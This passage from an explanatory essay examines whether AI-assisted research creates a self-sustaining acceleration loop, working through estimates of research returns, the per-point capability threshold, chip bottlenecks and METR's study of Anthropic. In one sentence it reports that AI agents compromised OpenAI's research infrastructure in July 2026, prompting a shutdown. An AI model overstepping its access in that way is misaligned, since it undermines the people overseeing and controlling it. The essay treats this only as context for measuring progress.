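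This pattern would arise if agents quickly found the easy improvements and could not reach the harder ones. But a large supply of easy improvements could keep a self-improvement loop going for some time. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whose argument appears in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics where models have recently advanced very quickly. He thinks they succeed there by persistently working through easy opportunities. The NanoGPT result is evidence against this, but only for one small task, and the agents' curve comes from a single run. A large company's research may offer many more easy improvements.

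### The 15 percent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues have roughly estimated whether the loop is strong enough to sustain itself. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that combines 37 benchmarks, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* They then calculate how much each extra ECI point would have to raise research productivity.

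The returns to research, r, are the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. According to a 2024 estimate, the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard falls to a third each year, which means software efficiency triples. The number of staff and the computing power for experiments have also roughly tripled each year, so r is about 1.

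To estimate how much capability a gain in efficiency brings, they assume that doubling efficiency helps as much as doubling training compute. In Epoch AI's data, each doubling of training compute goes with a rise of about 4.5 ECI points, or 6.5 points for each increase by a factor of e (about 2.72).

With an r of 1, research effort has to double for efficiency to double in the long run, and that doubling of efficiency adds 4.5 ECI points. The loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points are enough to double research effort again, or about 15 percent per point (1 divided by 6.5). Anthropic would meet this condition if moving from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, which scores one point higher, made its research 15 percent more productive.

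Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much each point has actually raised productivity, starting from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. They assume AI gave no benefit at first, because studies from that period had not clearly shown any productivity gain. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a survey for the system card of Mythos Preview, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model, the company's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded (1.09^16 ≈ 4).

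These numbers give a loop strength κ of about 0.56. With r = 1, r × κ is also about 0.56, which is too low for self-sustaining acceleration but would still multiply long-run growth from outside inputs by about 2.3.

### How firm are the two numbers?

The survey is probably the weakest input. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and METR's review cites earlier work on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Technical workers in a METR survey reported a gain of between 1.4 and 2 times, which over 16 points would be only 2 to 4 percent per point.

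The engineers were also judging their own work, and research depends on computing power as well as labor. One estimate assigns roughly a third of training costs to researchers' salaries. If labor accounts for a third of research effort too, making it four times as productive raises research effort by a factor of about 1.6, or 3 percent per point.

But 9 percent is an average over the whole period, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the value of a point to be rising. If the productivity gain rose from twofold to fourfold over the last four points alone, each of those points was worth about 19 percent, which is above the threshold.

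The threshold is just as uncertain. The 2024 estimate of a threefold yearly gain covers only pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from large amounts of text. Estimates for the whole training process range from 3.5-fold to tenfold a year. If efficiency grew tenfold a year while research effort still tripled, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would be only 7 percent, so the 9 percent estimate would exceed it.

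However, dividing growth rates gives r only when growth has settled at its long-run rate. For Stockfish, this shortcut gave a figure almost three times too high. An error of the same size here would raise the threshold to about 45 percent.

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a way to estimate the value of an ECI point without a survey. They treat AI systems as extra researchers, whose contribution depends on how many copies a company runs and how good they are. Older data imply that one point is worth as much as running 15 to 30 percent more copies. Multiplying that figure by the share of research spending that goes to running the systems gives the effect on total research effort. For one point to raise total effort by 15 percent, that share would have to be between half and all of the spending.

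AI companies have not published this share, though it is clearly growing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the proportion of its research computing devoted to coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. By August, its median researcher was using more than $600 worth of computing a day on agents, at customer prices.

The futurist Ramez Naam is more skeptical, and estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. On the figures of 15 and 9 percent, a loop less than twice as strong would be enough. Uncertain inputs can easily produce a difference of this size. For example, counting labor as only a third of research effort cuts the estimate from 9 to 3 percent, which leaves the loop about five times too weak.

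### Could a shortage of chips stop the loop?

Eth and Davidson are more optimistic about the strength of a loop that improves only software. They consider AI systems that could replace any remote employee at a leading AI company. Soon after building such systems, a company could run far more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers today, so Eth and Davidson expect progress to become much faster immediately. Whether progress would keep accelerating depends on r.

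They estimate r by comparing gains in software efficiency with growth in the number of researchers. In image recognition, for example, the computing power needed to run a system with a given level of performance fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months. They conclude from evidence in several fields that efficiency has probably grown faster than research effort, which would put r above 1.

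This method counts researchers but not the growing supply of computers they used. If past progress depended on that growth, automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips would achieve less, perhaps much less, than the method implies. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10 percent of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments.

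How much less depends on how well extra researchers can make up for missing chips. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If L is labor, E here is computing power for experiments and the two count equally, a standard formula for research effort is

R = (½L^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

Suppose L and E both start at 1, and a company then gets 100 times as much labor but no more chips. If σ is 2, research effort rises about 30-fold, because researchers can find useful work that needs few experiments. As σ approaches 1, the increase approaches tenfold. If σ is 0.5, research effort almost doubles, and even unlimited labor couldn't raise it further than double. κ then falls towards zero as automated researchers become more numerous, and the loop fades even if r is high.

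In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how readily labor and computing substitute for each other, using changes in their relative prices. Cunningham and colleagues describe the paper's findings as inconclusive. One difficulty is that nobody knows whether experiments must get bigger as the largest models do. If researchers can learn what they need from small models, better software lets them run more experiments on the same chips. If they can learn only from experiments close to full size, each experiment needs more computing as models grow, so the same chips can run fewer of them.

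A lack of data could also limit the loop. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that AI can write many mathematics problems and keep only those whose answers check out. This works less well where answers are hard to check.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore consider a loop that accelerates only a narrow set of skills. AI systems might keep getting better at improving algorithms without making similar progress in the skills that most jobs require. Even clear evidence of a self-sustaining loop in AI research would then not show whether AI as a whole was about to far exceed human ability.

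### Has progress sped up?

If AI systems contribute a great deal to research, progress should eventually speed up. In September 2026, Naam saw no sign that AI progress as a whole was accelerating. Anthropic reported that month that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration.

Stronger evidence came later that autumn. In a filing for its planned stock-market listing, Anthropic disclosed that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. A few days afterwards, METR released a study based on extensive access to the company. The study's main finding, quoted in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, was that as of October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

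In a passage that Noahpinion quotes, METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration that began in late 2025. It guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. If so, progress is now twice as fast as before the acceleration, but would be only about 1.2 times as fast without AI's help.

This is better evidence for a working research loop than any of the companies' automation figures, because METR looked at the rate of improvement and considered another cause. It still doesn't show that the loop sustains itself. If r × κ is about one half, the loop would eventually double the pace and then stop accelerating, unless outside inputs began to grow faster.

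The finding is also hard for outsiders to check. METR used Anthropic's internal version of the capability index, and much of the data is not public. Hyperdimensional, whose author works at OpenAI, describes criticisms from two researchers at rival companies, David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, both speaking for themselves. Their criticisms were that the study lacked rigor, partly because Anthropic had removed so much from the public version, and that spending on computing power was growing even faster than capability.

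The point about spending is compatible with METR's finding on training computation, because a company can keep the growth of its training runs steady while buying many more chips for experiments. More experiments would speed up progress without any help from AI. METR's figure of 80 percent is a guess about how to divide credit between AI and causes like this one.

Several forecasters nevertheless changed their predictions. According to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, the AI Futures Project now expects major advances sooner, and Christiano, whose earlier work argued for a gradual takeoff, expects very rapid progress very soon. These revisions respond to the study's findings, so they are not further evidence of the loop.

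### Separating the loop from everything else

Stockfish's record was useful partly because testing and progress did not simply rise together. In AI, almost every input has grown at once. Total staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and the world's supply of AI chips now grows about 3.3-fold a year. The computing power used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. When models improve faster while these inputs are also growing, the growth curve alone cannot show how much of the gain came from AI's help with research.

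OpenAI's own figures have this problem. Experiments per active experimenter rose along with use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and reached a record in August 2026. But OpenAI notes that its available computing power had also grown significantly. According to Noahpinion's summary of their work, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that AI progress has accelerated, but that each further unit of progress costs more. More spending could explain part of the acceleration even if research were getting harder.

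The extra spending is also partly a result of AI progress, because better models help pay for it. Subtracting its effect would isolate the research loop but remove the economic loop. If the effect is left in, gains from spending would be counted as gains from AI's research.

A sudden change in the use of AI, made for reasons unrelated to the pace of research, would help separate these effects. OpenAI's safety problems in the summer of 2026 nearly provided one. On July 20, after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training. On August 7, it further restricted where staff could run its Astra model, after early evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities.

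In the following week, computing power for Astra-class models in the training work OpenAI analyzed fell by 59 percent. Computing power for other models rose by 17 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the decline. OpenAI did not report whether research slowed. A slowdown would have been hard to interpret because the restrictions also hindered experiments on Astra itself, so the results would not have shown whether lost AI help or lost experiments caused it.

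Most of the evidence also comes from companies measuring themselves. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of its research Claude leads, and OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide whether its agents had succeeded. A company that wants to impress investors has a reason to choose flattering measures, although one that fears regulation might prefer modest ones. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators and give them access comparable to its own employees'. The evaluators could check the records, but they would still have to separate the effects of inputs that grow together.

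Experiments within the companies would address that problem more directly. Cunningham and colleagues propose a randomized trial to measure how much extra capability adds to productivity. A company could give some research teams its newest model and others an older one, while keeping staffing and computing power equal. This would resemble the swap test for self-editing agents, except that the teams would be doing the research that goes into the next model.

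The two models would need to be several ECI points apart. With a difference of one point, the trial would have to distinguish a 15 percent advantage from a 9 percent one, which would be difficult because research results vary so much between teams. With a difference of five points, those rates imply that teams with the newer model would be about 2 times or 1.5 times as productive. Companies could also vary each team's computing power to see whether the advantage disappears when chips are scarce. Such trials would slow some teams down, since they would have to work with worse tools for months. An easier but less reliable option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice as much computing power, or both.
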